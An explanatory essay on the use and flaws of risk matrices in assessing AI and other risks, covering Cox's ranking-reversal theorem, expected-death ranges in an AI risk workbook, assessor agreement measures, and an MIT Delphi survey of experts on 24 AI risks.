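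In practice, the company usually decides how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tolerances for AI risk as often implicit in company policies and practices, although some regulatory regimes define unacceptable risks and attach legal consequences to them. Under the European code, the provider also sets its own acceptance criteria.

NVIDIA uses a separate score from 1 to 5 to decide who must approve a product. This score depends on the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model gets a 5 and needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. A model with a 4 needs approval from a business unit's leader. At 3 and below, engineering teams document the results themselves. Safeguards such as filters don't normally lower this score, but technically restricting a model to a well-defined use can. NVIDIA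 attaches no such requirements to the score from 1 to 64. Stelling and colleagues found no stated limit on that score, and point out that NVIDIA could easily set one for the score after safeguards. They would prefer a limit in concrete terms, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, because a limit such as 10 out of 64 would be hard to justify.

All twelve companies, including NVIDIA, scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine this implicit limit or notice when it weakens.

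A published limit gives assessors a reason to adjust their ratings to stay within it. The hospital's original 8.6% chance of an injury is just below the 10% boundary between two of the workbook's likelihood levels, and a small increase in the assumed error rate would move it above. An assessor who knows that the higher level would delay the launch may find a lower error rate more convincing. The hospital can reduce this temptation by having the board finalize the table before anyone rates a scenario.

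## When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

A company that can't deal with all its risks at once will usually start with those at the highest level. This makes sense only if a higher level means a larger risk, which no matrix can guarantee. A matrix can give the same level to risks of very different size, a fault known as range compression. It can also give the higher level to the smaller of two risks, which is called a ranking reversal. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows that careful design can rule out the worst reversals but not all of them.

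### Cox's three conditions

Cox puts probability and harm on scales from 0 to 1 and takes the size of a risk to be their product. A matrix divides the resulting square into cells and colours them green for the lowest level, red for the highest and yellow for anything in between. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, explains the three conditions that Cox thinks a matrix should meet:

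- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in probability and harm can't turn a green risk straight into a red one.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. Cox requires this only for red and green, because lines joining equal risks curve across the square while the edges of cells are straight, so no grid can manage it for every colour.

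Together, these conditions rule out most of the matrices people draw, even though the conditions are lenient. Weak consistency, for example, allows any number of mistakes about yellow risks.

Suppose a green cell covers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 and harms from 0.4 to 0.6, and a red cell sharing an edge with it covers the same probabilities but harms from 0.6 to 0.8. A risk with a probability of 0.59 and a harm of 0.59 is green, and its size is about 0.35. A risk with a probability of 0.41 and a harm of 0.61 is red, but its size is only 0.25. The same reversal happens at any shared edge, because the green side always contains a risk with almost the same harm and a higher probability. So under weak consistency, red and green cells cannot share an edge.

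Red can't appear in the lowest row or column either. The lowest probability category starts at zero, so it includes a one-in-a-million chance of the worst possible harm, which is a smaller risk than many in the green corner.

Adding the other two conditions makes the whole of the lowest row and column green, and keeps red out of the second-lowest row and column. For a matrix with three colours and three categories on each scale, this leaves only one pattern:

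| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Serious** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Minor** | Green | Green | Green |

With four categories on each scale there is also only one pattern, in which the four cells in the top right corner are red.

The hospital's table doesn't follow Cox's pattern, and it fails betweenness. It rates a serious and unlikely harm "low" and a severe and possible harm "high", and those two cells touch at a corner. If a risk's severity and likelihood estimates are both just below the boundaries, slight increases in both would move it from the lowest level to the highest.

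But Cox's pattern would also rate every unlikely but severe harm "low", including permanent liver damage in a child. The hospital would be right to reject this. The pattern depends on dividing each scale into equal parts, so that "unlikely" means anything from zero to one in three. A hospital that defines "unlikely" as below 1% doesn't need to rate every unlikely harm "low", although it should still avoid a table in which "low" cells touch "high" ones.

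### Fewer than one pair in ten

Cox found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Even the permitted pattern doesn't do much better. Suppose that hazards fall evenly over the square, so that five in nine are green, three are yellow and one is red. Two hazards chosen at random then fall into three cases:

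| Colours of the pair | Share of pairs | What the colours show |
|---|---|---|
| **The same** | 43% | Nothing about which is larger |
| **One yellow, one not** | 44% | The likely order, but the ranges overlap |
| **One green, one red** | 12% | The correct order, with certainty |

The permitted pattern with four categories on each scale raises the last figure to 22%.

Cox's figure covers only the pairs that a matrix is certain to rank correctly. Most of the other pairs are ties, or pairs that the matrix probably ranks correctly but could get wrong, so the figure does not imply an error rate of over 90%. How much the ties and possible errors matter depends on how the company uses the risk levels. If it has four risks rated red and money for only one safeguard, the levels don't help it choose among them.

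Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who helped build software for making risk matrices, answers Cox point by point in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He goes too far in writing that no tool can consistently compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of risks correctly. Anyone can compare two numerical estimates that differ, and though the estimates may be wrong, comparing them adds no further error. He argues more convincingly that any risk among the top ten needs attention, so it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

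### When severe harms are rare

People usually fix or ban anything that is both very harmful and very common, so the hazards that remain tend to be either common and mild or rare and severe. Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance at ranking such hazards.

In his example, probability equals 0.75 minus harm, so the worse a harm is, the rarer it is. The matrix has only two categories on each scale, with the cut at 0.5. A risk that is below the cut on both scales is "low", and a risk that is above it on one scale is "medium". Here are seven such risks:

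| Harm | Probability | Level | Size of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. If $c$ is the harm, the size of the risk is

$$R = c\,(0.75 - c)$$

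which is largest when $c$ is 0.375, in the middle of the "low" cell, and falls to 0.125 at the two points where the level changes. All the "low" risks are therefore above 0.125 and none of the "medium" ones are. Whenever two of these risks have different levels, the matrix puts them in the wrong order, whereas someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". The result is the same if any other number between 0.5 and 1 replaces 0.75.

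In a later reply, Talbot objects that hardly anyone uses a matrix with two categories on each scale, and that Cox's points apply to poorly designed matrices. He is right about this example, because the three-category pattern that Cox permits ranks the same risks correctly. The ones in the middle are yellow, the others are green, and every yellow risk is larger than every green one. The hospital's table would do worse if its scales had equal steps, because it would rate the mildest and the most severe of these risks "medium" and larger ones between them "low".

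In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. They used Canadian figures for how common each infection was and gave each a severity score from 10 to 100,000. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. They then put the infections in a matrix with logarithmic scales and compared each one's risk level with its frequency multiplied by its severity.

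They found no reversals among the 12 infections, but they did find range compression, since the largest risk in the lowest level was 1,000 times the smallest. None of the infections reached the top two levels, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst dangers. To test the matrix further, the researchers fitted a curve to the data and used it to invent four more hazards. The matrix rated two of these "medium", although their risks were only 0.21 and 0.5 and the TT virus, rated "low", had a risk of 3.

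Even these reversals depend on the severity scores, which the researchers assigned by judgement. The TT virus isn't known to make anyone ill, but it has a risk of 3 because 30% of donors carry it and the lowest severity score is 10. If the lowest score were 1, its risk would be 0.3, and one of the two reversals would disappear. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data. They advise assessors to check whether severe harms are rarer among the hazards they are rating, and to compare the levels with numerical estimates when they have any.

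AI assessors should expect this pattern too. The drafting system makes small mistakes daily, while nobody has yet used an AI model to cause a pandemic. The scenarios a company most needs to compare often differ in this way, with one more severe and the other more likely.

### The workbook's levels in expected deaths

A common reply to Cox is that his equal steps are unrealistic and that logarithmic scales solve much of the problem. They do help. Suppose that every category on both scales covers a factor of ten, and that the level rises by one with each step on either scale. Each cell then covers a factor of 100, and in suitable units level $k$ contains risks of size

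$$10^k \text{ to } 10^{k+2}$$

Level 3 runs from 1,000 to 100,000 and level 4 from 10,000 to 1,000,000, so a risk at level 3 can be up to ten times as large as one at level 4. But level 5 starts at 100,000, where level 3 ends, so risks two levels apart are always in the right order. A tenfold error between neighbouring levels is tolerable in a first sorting, since the estimates themselves are often off by more than that.

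The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment is much further from this ideal, mainly because its severity levels are so wide. Wisakanto and colleagues give ranges for probability and deaths, and multiplying the ends of those ranges shows which risks each level can contain. At the top of the scale, deaths can't exceed the 8 billion people alive.

| Risk level | Smallest risk (expected deaths) | Largest risk (expected deaths) |
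|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.01 | 350 |
| **5** | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| **6** | 5 | 500,000 |
| **7** | 70 | 5 million |
| **8** | 4,000 | 80 million |
| **9** | 350,000 | 8 billion |

The smallest risk at level 6 is a one-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths, which is 5 expected deaths. The largest is just under a one-in-1,000 chance of just under 500 million deaths, or nearly 500,000 expected deaths. Both get a 6, although the second is nearly 100,000 times as large.

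Level 7, meanwhile, starts at only 70 expected deaths, from a 10% chance of 700 deaths. So a risk at level 6 can be about 7,000 times as large as one at level 7. Large reversals don't require such extreme values. Consider two scenarios for the same year:

- A faulty AI system for directing ambulances has a 12% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. This is severity 3 and likelihood 8, so the risk level is 7. The expected harm is 120 deaths.
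- An engineered pathogen has a one-in-2,000 chance of killing 100 million people. This is severity 5 and likelihood 5, so the risk level is 6. The expected harm is 50,000 deaths.

A company that addressed risks rated 7 before those rated 6 would start with the ambulance scenario, even though the other scenario has over 400 times the expected harm.

Reversals can happen even between levels three apart. A level 9 risk can be as small as 350,000 expected deaths, which is less than the largest risk at level 6. Levels four or more apart are always in the right order, provided that nobody has rounded a probability down into the workbook's bottom row. An assessor can therefore trust that a 9 is a larger risk than a 4, but not that a 7 is larger than a 6. The table also easily passes Cox's test of weak consistency, because no risk at level 0 exceeds 0.008 expected deaths.

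Much of the width comes from severity level 5, which covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. Splitting it at about 40 million deaths would reduce its range from a factor of more than 140 to about 12 in each half, close to the tenfold steps on the likelihood scale. Better-designed cells would make the workbook's reversals smaller and less frequent, but neighbouring levels will overlap as long as the cells are rectangles.

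### Thirty papers and 24 problems

The possibility of bad matrices would matter less if the people who promote matrices mostly drew good ones. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined the matrices that promoters use in the petroleum industry. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), the three searched a database of the industry's technical papers and found 407 from 2000 onwards that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30.

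Most of the 30 papers coloured their cells inconsistently. For example, some had red cells that were less risky than some of their yellow ones. Thomas adds that the papers didn't discuss other methods or the pros and cons of matrices. The sample shows that published examples, which other companies may copy, are often faulty. It includes only papers that promote matrices, so it can't show how well the average company uses them.

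The three researchers also described a problem that was new to the literature. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave higher numbers to worse categories and five gave lower numbers to worse ones. This sounds harmless, but it can reverse the ranking when an assessor multiplies. Take one scenario with the worst severity and the lowest likelihood, and another in the middle of both scales:

| | Worst category is 5 | Worst category is 1 |
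|---|---|---|
| **Worst severity, lowest likelihood** | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| **Middle of both scales** | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| **Which one ranks as worse** | The middling scenario, because 9 is higher | The extreme scenario, because 5 is lower |

The facts are the same in both columns. A lookup table like the workbook's doesn't have this problem, nor does adding the numbers.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could greatly alter the order of the risks. In one matrix, the top category covered any loss above $20 million, so an accident costing just over $20 million rated the same as a $50 billion disaster on the scale of BP's 2010 oil spill. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. This is a real gap given how long companies have used them, but it isn't evidence that matrices make decisions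 worse.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) has the longest list of complaints. It describes 24 problems and recommends abandoning matrices altogether. In one example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On scales from 1 to 4, the car gets a 2 for the size of the leak and a 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane gets a 4 and a 1, which multiply to 4. The matrix therefore ranks the car's leak above the plane's, even though the plane loses almost eight times as much oil, 200 litres a year compared with 26. Krisper mistakenly puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which makes the difference look only twofold. The ranking depends on rounding, though. Twice a year falls between the "yearly" and "monthly" categories, and choosing "monthly" would raise the plane's score to 8.

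Krisper borrows a second example from Cox that doesn't depend on rounding. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The top frequency category on the American military's 1993 matrix has no upper limit, just as the petroleum matrix has no upper limit on losses. Both machines arguably belong in that category, so the one with the larger spill gets the higher risk level, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

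Krisper's list of 24 problems overstates the case against matrices because several of them overlap. Range compression, neglect of uncertainty and errors at category boundaries all come from replacing a number with a category, and correlation between probability and harm is listed twice. Other problems, such as overlooking an important factor, also affect numerical methods, as Krisper acknowledges. Krisper's group was developing its own numerical tool, so it may have had a motive to criticize matrices. But readers can check the arithmetic in the examples themselves, and it is correct apart from the car's total.

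### Discussion and screening

Many defenders of matrices argue that a matrix gets people talking, rather than that it ranks risks accurately. Talbot describes a workshop about a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The staff first rate a minor injury from slipping as unlikely, then raise the likelihood when their records show that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. They also raise the severity when they realise that an injury would lead to an internal inquiry. The example is hypothetical but plausible. However, the benefit comes from looking at the records, and staff who had to write down a percentage would have had the same reason to look.

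When Bratvold presented the petroleum research at a conference, practitioners replied that matrices were good for communication despite their flaws. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* quotes his answer: "Risk management is important, why should the goal be to keep it simple?" He added that people who use matrices are having the wrong conversation. Vatanpour and colleagues, however, think a matrix can start a useful discussion of what might go wrong, as long as its output doesn't become the decision.

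Screening is a stronger defence, because a company can check whether it works. The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices early in a project as a "coarse sift" to find the issues that need detailed analysis. A matrix used this way can order some pairs wrongly, as long as nothing important is discarded. Suppose a company wants to examine every scenario with at least 100 expected deaths. On the workbook's table it would have to examine everything from level 4 upwards, because a level 4 scenario can have up to 350 expected deaths and a level 3 scenario no more than 4. This would include some scenarios with only a hundredth of an expected death, which takes extra time but does no harm. If the company chose level 6 as its cut-off because 6 sounds high, it could discard a scenario with 5,000 expected deaths.

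So a matrix can work as a filter if the assessor bases the cut-off on the largest risk the discarded levels could contain. This requires categories with numerical ranges, which the hospital's table lacks. The filter also depends on accurate ratings.

Screening doesn't resolve Cox's criticism about spending. Even a perfect ranking of risks by size wouldn't tell a company where to put its money, because that also depends on what each safeguard costs and how much it achieves. Talbot agrees and says that choosing safeguards is the manager's job. For example, the leaking pipe is a low risk, but a plumber is cheap, so the office should fix it anyway. A company that spent its money on the highest-rated risks first would run out before it got to the pipe.

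### Is expected harm the right measure?

All these tests count the risk with the greater expected harm as the larger one. Many people would give extra weight to large disasters, which can destroy the institutions that help people recover. The Dutch guidelines for chemical sites also give them extra weight. If this is justified, some of the reversals aren't mistakes.

Someone who is especially worried about global catastrophes would accept some of the workbook's reversals. For example, the table gives a level of 7 to a one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths and a level of 6 to a 9% chance of 30,000 deaths, although the first has an expected harm of 500 deaths and the second 2,700. The same person would consider the error in the ambulance example more serious, because the table ranks the pathogen below the ambulances although the pathogen could cause the larger disaster and has the greater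 expected harm.

No table can satisfy everyone's view of disasters, but Cox's argument about shared edges applies to any view in which a risk gets larger as its probability or harm increases, and small changes in either change its size only slightly. Wherever two neighbouring cells have different levels, some risk just inside the lower-rated cell will be almost as harmful as one just inside the higher-rated cell but likelier, or almost as likely but more harmful. On any such view the first risk is larger, so the matrix ranks the pair wrongly. Design can limit the size of the error, which is why a tenfold grid is so much better than the workbook's.

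The workbook ranks two scenarios in the wrong order only when one is more harmful and the other is more likely. Range compression can occur without this trade-off. Two equally likely disasters can get the same level even if one would kill a hundred times as many people as the other.

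## How far assessors agree, and what agreement shows

A second assessor might rate the hospital's overdose scenario "unlikely" where the first chose "possible". The risk level would then fall from "high" to "medium", even though the system and the table were the same. Reliability is the extent to which assessors give the same scenario the same rating, and validity is the extent to which that rating is right.

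Assessors can be reliable, in that they agree with each other, without being valid, in that their ratings are correct. If both of the hospital's assessors relied on a supplier's report that understated the error rate, they could agree on "unlikely" and both be wrong. But assessors who disagree can't all be valid, because when two of them give the same scenario different ratings, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of scenarios, they must each be wrong on at least 15% on average.

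Most of the evidence on ratings of severe AI risks is about reliability, or whether assessors agree, which can be measured by having a second assessor rate the same scenarios. There is little evidence on validity, or whether the ratings are accurate, because measuring it requires a record of what happened afterwards, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of scenarios on which two assessors match. It ignores how far apart they are when they differ, and it gives them credit for matching by luck. Weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, deals with both problems. In its simplest version,

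$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average number of steps between the two assessors' ratings of the same scenario, and $D_e$ is the average number of steps if every rating by one assessor is paired with every rating by the other. Identical ratings give 1, and ratings that match no better than random pairs give 0.

Here are two assessors' likelihood ratings for ten of the hospital's scenarios:

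| | Second: unlikely | Second: possible | Second: likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: unlikely** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **First: possible** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **First: likely** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They match on seven scenarios and are one step apart on three, so $D_o$ is 0.3. The first assessor used the three categories 5, 3 and 2 times, and the second used them 5, 4 and 1 times. Pairing every rating with every other gives 100 pairs that are 76 steps apart in total, so $D_e$ is 0.76 and

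$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.3}{0.76} \approx 0.61$$

Suppose the assessors instead rate ten scenarios that nearly everyone considers unlikely. Each rates nine "unlikely" and one "possible", but they choose different scenarios as "possible". They match on eight out of ten, which is better than before, but $D_o$ is 0.2 and $D_e$ is 0.18, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. They agree that most of the scenarios are unlikely but disagree about which one isn't, and the hospital wanted to know which one. Assessors of AI catastrophes should expect the same problem, since most of their likelihood ratings will be near the bottom of the scale.

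Kappa counts the steps between ratings, so it treats every one-step disagreement as equally serious, even though on the workbook's scale the step from severity 5 to severity 6 covers far more deaths than the step from 1 to 2.

### Several people, the same hazards

David Ball and John Watt tested agreement in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), using hazards from public leisure activities and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attributed much of this variation to worldviews and beliefs, which assessors seldom state. This is discouraging for AI, because leisure hazards are much more familiar than those a new model might pose.

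Language models could make ratings more consistent, and they are cheap enough to rate every scenario many times. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, propose a Delphi panel of synthetic experts for prioritizing risks where no objective answer exists. They present the method as reproducible, which it may well be. But ten copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a rating is correct than agreement among ten people who studied the problem separately. A fair test would use scenarios with known outcomes, which is impossible for the problems the method is meant for.

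### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study that researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran with 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to qualify. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. From the second round on, the experts could revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

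For each risk, the expert spread 100 points over five severity levels to show how bad the harm would be over the next five years:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Negligible** | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| **2. Minor** | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| **3. Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
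| **4. Severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| **5. Catastrophic** | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale covers eight other kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and democracy. It has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers created this gap when they raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion, after testers pointed out that $10 billion was too low.

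The experts did the exercise twice. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
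|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| **Power centralization** | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, only five did, including three of those in the table. The other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had an average chance of at least 5%.

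The lower risk ratings in the condition with mitigations are weak evidence that mitigations would work. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Anyone asked to rate the same risk with and without sensible precautions will also tend to rate it lower with them.

### How much the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table are easy to misread as the range of the experts' opinions. They show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and an average can be precise even when the people behind it disagree widely. About 120 experts claimed to know about dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation between experts of roughly

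$$s \approx \sqrt{120} \times \frac{26.4 - 16.9}{3.92} \approx 27$$

percentage points. The average is only 21.5% and nobody can go below zero, so many experts must have given much lower figures and a minority much higher ones. "Experts put the chance at about 20%" is a poor description of such a group.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the same pattern. Experts' average severity ratings clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to give "catastrophic". They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) and power centralization, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

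Some of the disagreement came from the scale. One expert on discrimination wrote that biased AI decisions were sure to cost more than $2 billion a year, which is "severe" in the column for money. Another expected systematic discrimination affecting millions of people and gave 70 of the 100 points to "substantial", which in the column for discrimination includes "institutionalized" discrimination. They could agree on every fact and still give different ratings because they used different columns. A third asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the extra harm compared with the method it replaces. For example, the extra harm from a medical formula that underestimates some patients' need for a kidney transplant depends on whether those patients would otherwise have had a better test or none.

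The paper doesn't report how far the severity ratings converged from one round to the next, although the data are public and someone else could calculate it. Convergence would be hard to interpret anyway. An expert might move towards the group because somebody made a good argument, or because it is uncomfortable to be the only one at 80%. The survey form also made it easier not to change a rating, since it came with each expert's earlier answers filled in and a busy expert could leave them as they were.

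The researchers did set a test for consensus on how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users, are to each risk. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% exactly on it (the supplement gives 50%). Experts passed this test in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The test itself probably explains part of the difference. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, which nearly meets the second condition, whereas the median can be 3 with far fewer answers at 3.

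### Whether the experts were right

Nobody can check the forecasts before 2030, and they may be too high for several reasons. People worried about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and 20% of the 826 people invited by methods that the researchers could track completed this one. The experts also rated only their own specialities, which they may worry about more than other people do. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

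The researchers reply that the averages are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting websites. That is weak support, since a factor of ten separates 20% from 2%. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophe" includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

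A headline in MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states as fact that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, though the text below it attributes this to the experts. The paper more carefully describes the figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

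All 272 experts in the survey could also pick up to three risks that concerned them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. This may be because everyone answered the question about concern, while only specialists rated severity, or because people worry about things that the severity scale leaves out. Either way, the priority given to overreliance depends heavily on the question asked.

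### Averaging the category numbers

The average severity in the table is what MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calls "expected severity". The researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and weight each number by the points it received. For a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, this gives

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

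Despite its name, the score is an average of category numbers on an ordinal scale, not a measure of expected harm. Moving ten percentage points from negligible to minor raises it by 0.1, as does moving ten from severe to catastrophic, although the first change might mean some broken bones and the second a million deaths.

The ranking can therefore be badly wrong. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3 and causes at most 99 deaths. A risk with an 80% chance of negligible harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe scores 1.8, but its expected harm is at least 200,000 deaths.

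The levels could be treated as roughly logarithmic, since the higher ones cover increasingly wide ranges. That would justify a score that adds the severity and likelihood levels for a single outcome, but not one that averages severity levels over several outcomes. If there is an even chance of 1 death and of 1 million deaths, averaging the logarithms gives 1,000 deaths, while the expected number is about 500,000. Averaging logarithms never overstates the expected harm, and it understates it most when a small chance of catastrophe accounts for most of that harm.

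In the study's results, small differences in score can accompany large differences in the estimated chance of catastrophe. The five highest-rated risks score within 0.05 points of each other, but the estimated chance of catastrophe is about two-thirds higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. Mitigations lowered the score by only 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, but they cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half.

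MIT FutureTech also plots the severity score against the chance of at least substantial harm. The chart looks like a risk matrix, but both axes come from the same 100 points. That score already includes the probabilities, so the two axes partly repeat the same information.

The researchers had a reason not to convert every harm into deaths or dollars, since the scale also covers harms such as the collapse of democracy. But they didn't need a single score, because the points contain more information. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a set of interactive charts, lets readers rank the risks by the chance of catastrophe or see the full spread over the five levels. Either view is a better guide to priorities than the average.

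### Keeping the highest rating

A company usually has only a handful of assessors and needs one rating per scenario. The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment strongly recommends using a team, and Wisakanto and colleagues adapted its procedure for disagreements from the Delphi technique. The assessors first rate each scenario independently. Where their ratings differ significantly, they compare assumptions and reasoning, which may reveal a path to harm that only one of them thought of. They don't have to agree fully, and the team keeps the highest reasonable estimate that remains after this discussion.

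This last step creates a bias. If each of five assessors independently has a 20% chance of rating a scenario too high, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

It is 36% with two assessors and 89% with ten. Adding competent people to the team therefore tends to raise the risk level, even if the system is no more dangerous. A company that wants a low level has a reason to keep its team small. The workbook's report card lists who was on the team, so a reader can at least check the team's size before comparing two systems.

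Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest estimate on purpose, to prevent underestimation. The method is extremely good at that. Suppose each assessor also has a 20% chance of rating the scenario too low. Keeping the highest of five ratings and taking the median then give these results:

| | Too high | Right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest rating** | 67% | 33% | 0.03% |
| **Median rating** | 6% | 88% | 6% |

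The highest of the five ratings is too low only if all five assessors rated the risk too low. By these figures, it is the better choice if an underestimate does more than about eleven times as much harm as an overestimate. That is easy to believe for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but less obvious for the hospital, where an inflated rating could delay a system that gets patients faster answers.

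Discussion should reduce the bias, since an assessor who can't defend a high rating may withdraw it. If assessors withdraw half of the ratings that are too high, the chance that at least one remains falls from 67% to 41%. Outside experts who reviewed the workbook suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. If these cut each assessor's chance of overrating to 5%, the chance that at least one person on the team overrates would be 23%, even without discussion.

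The calculation also assumes that the assessors make mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, the chances of an overestimate and of an underestimate both stay at 20%, and the rule provides none of the safety it was meant to. A team whose members have different backgrounds is therefore more useful than a large team whose members have read the same papers.

Keeping the highest estimate suits only small teams. In the Delphi study, the estimates from experts on dangerous capabilities varied so widely that at least one expert must have given a chance of catastrophe more than twice the average. In a group that large, the result under this rule is the most worried person's estimate, unless the others can persuade that person that it is unreasonable. Publishing the median next to the highest rating would show readers how much the rule raises the risk level.

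### What readers take from a matrix

Decision-makers who didn't take part in the assessment may see only the finished matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments on whether members of the British public can use one. They modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, with five levels on each scale. Each likelihood level covers probabilities about five times those of the level below, so a drop from level 5 to level 4 lowers the probability much more than a drop from level 2 to level 1.

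In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw invented flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two risks had had its likelihood reduced the most. People with the standard matrix answered 7.6 correctly on average and people with the text 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people with the growing-cell matrix, who averaged 7.75, scored significantly higher than those with the text, in a comparison that adjusted for skill with numbers.

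The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which showed how much each level differed from the last. The researchers measured effects with Cohen's $f$, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large.

| Change | Average score out of 18 | Effect size ($f$) |
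|---|---|---|
| **Labels 1 to 625 instead of 1 to 5** | 10.39 instead of 7.61 | 0.41 |
| **Standard matrix, growing cells or text** | 9.11, 9.28 or 8.57 | 0.09 |
| **Explanations on the axes instead of in a separate key** | No clear overall difference | – |

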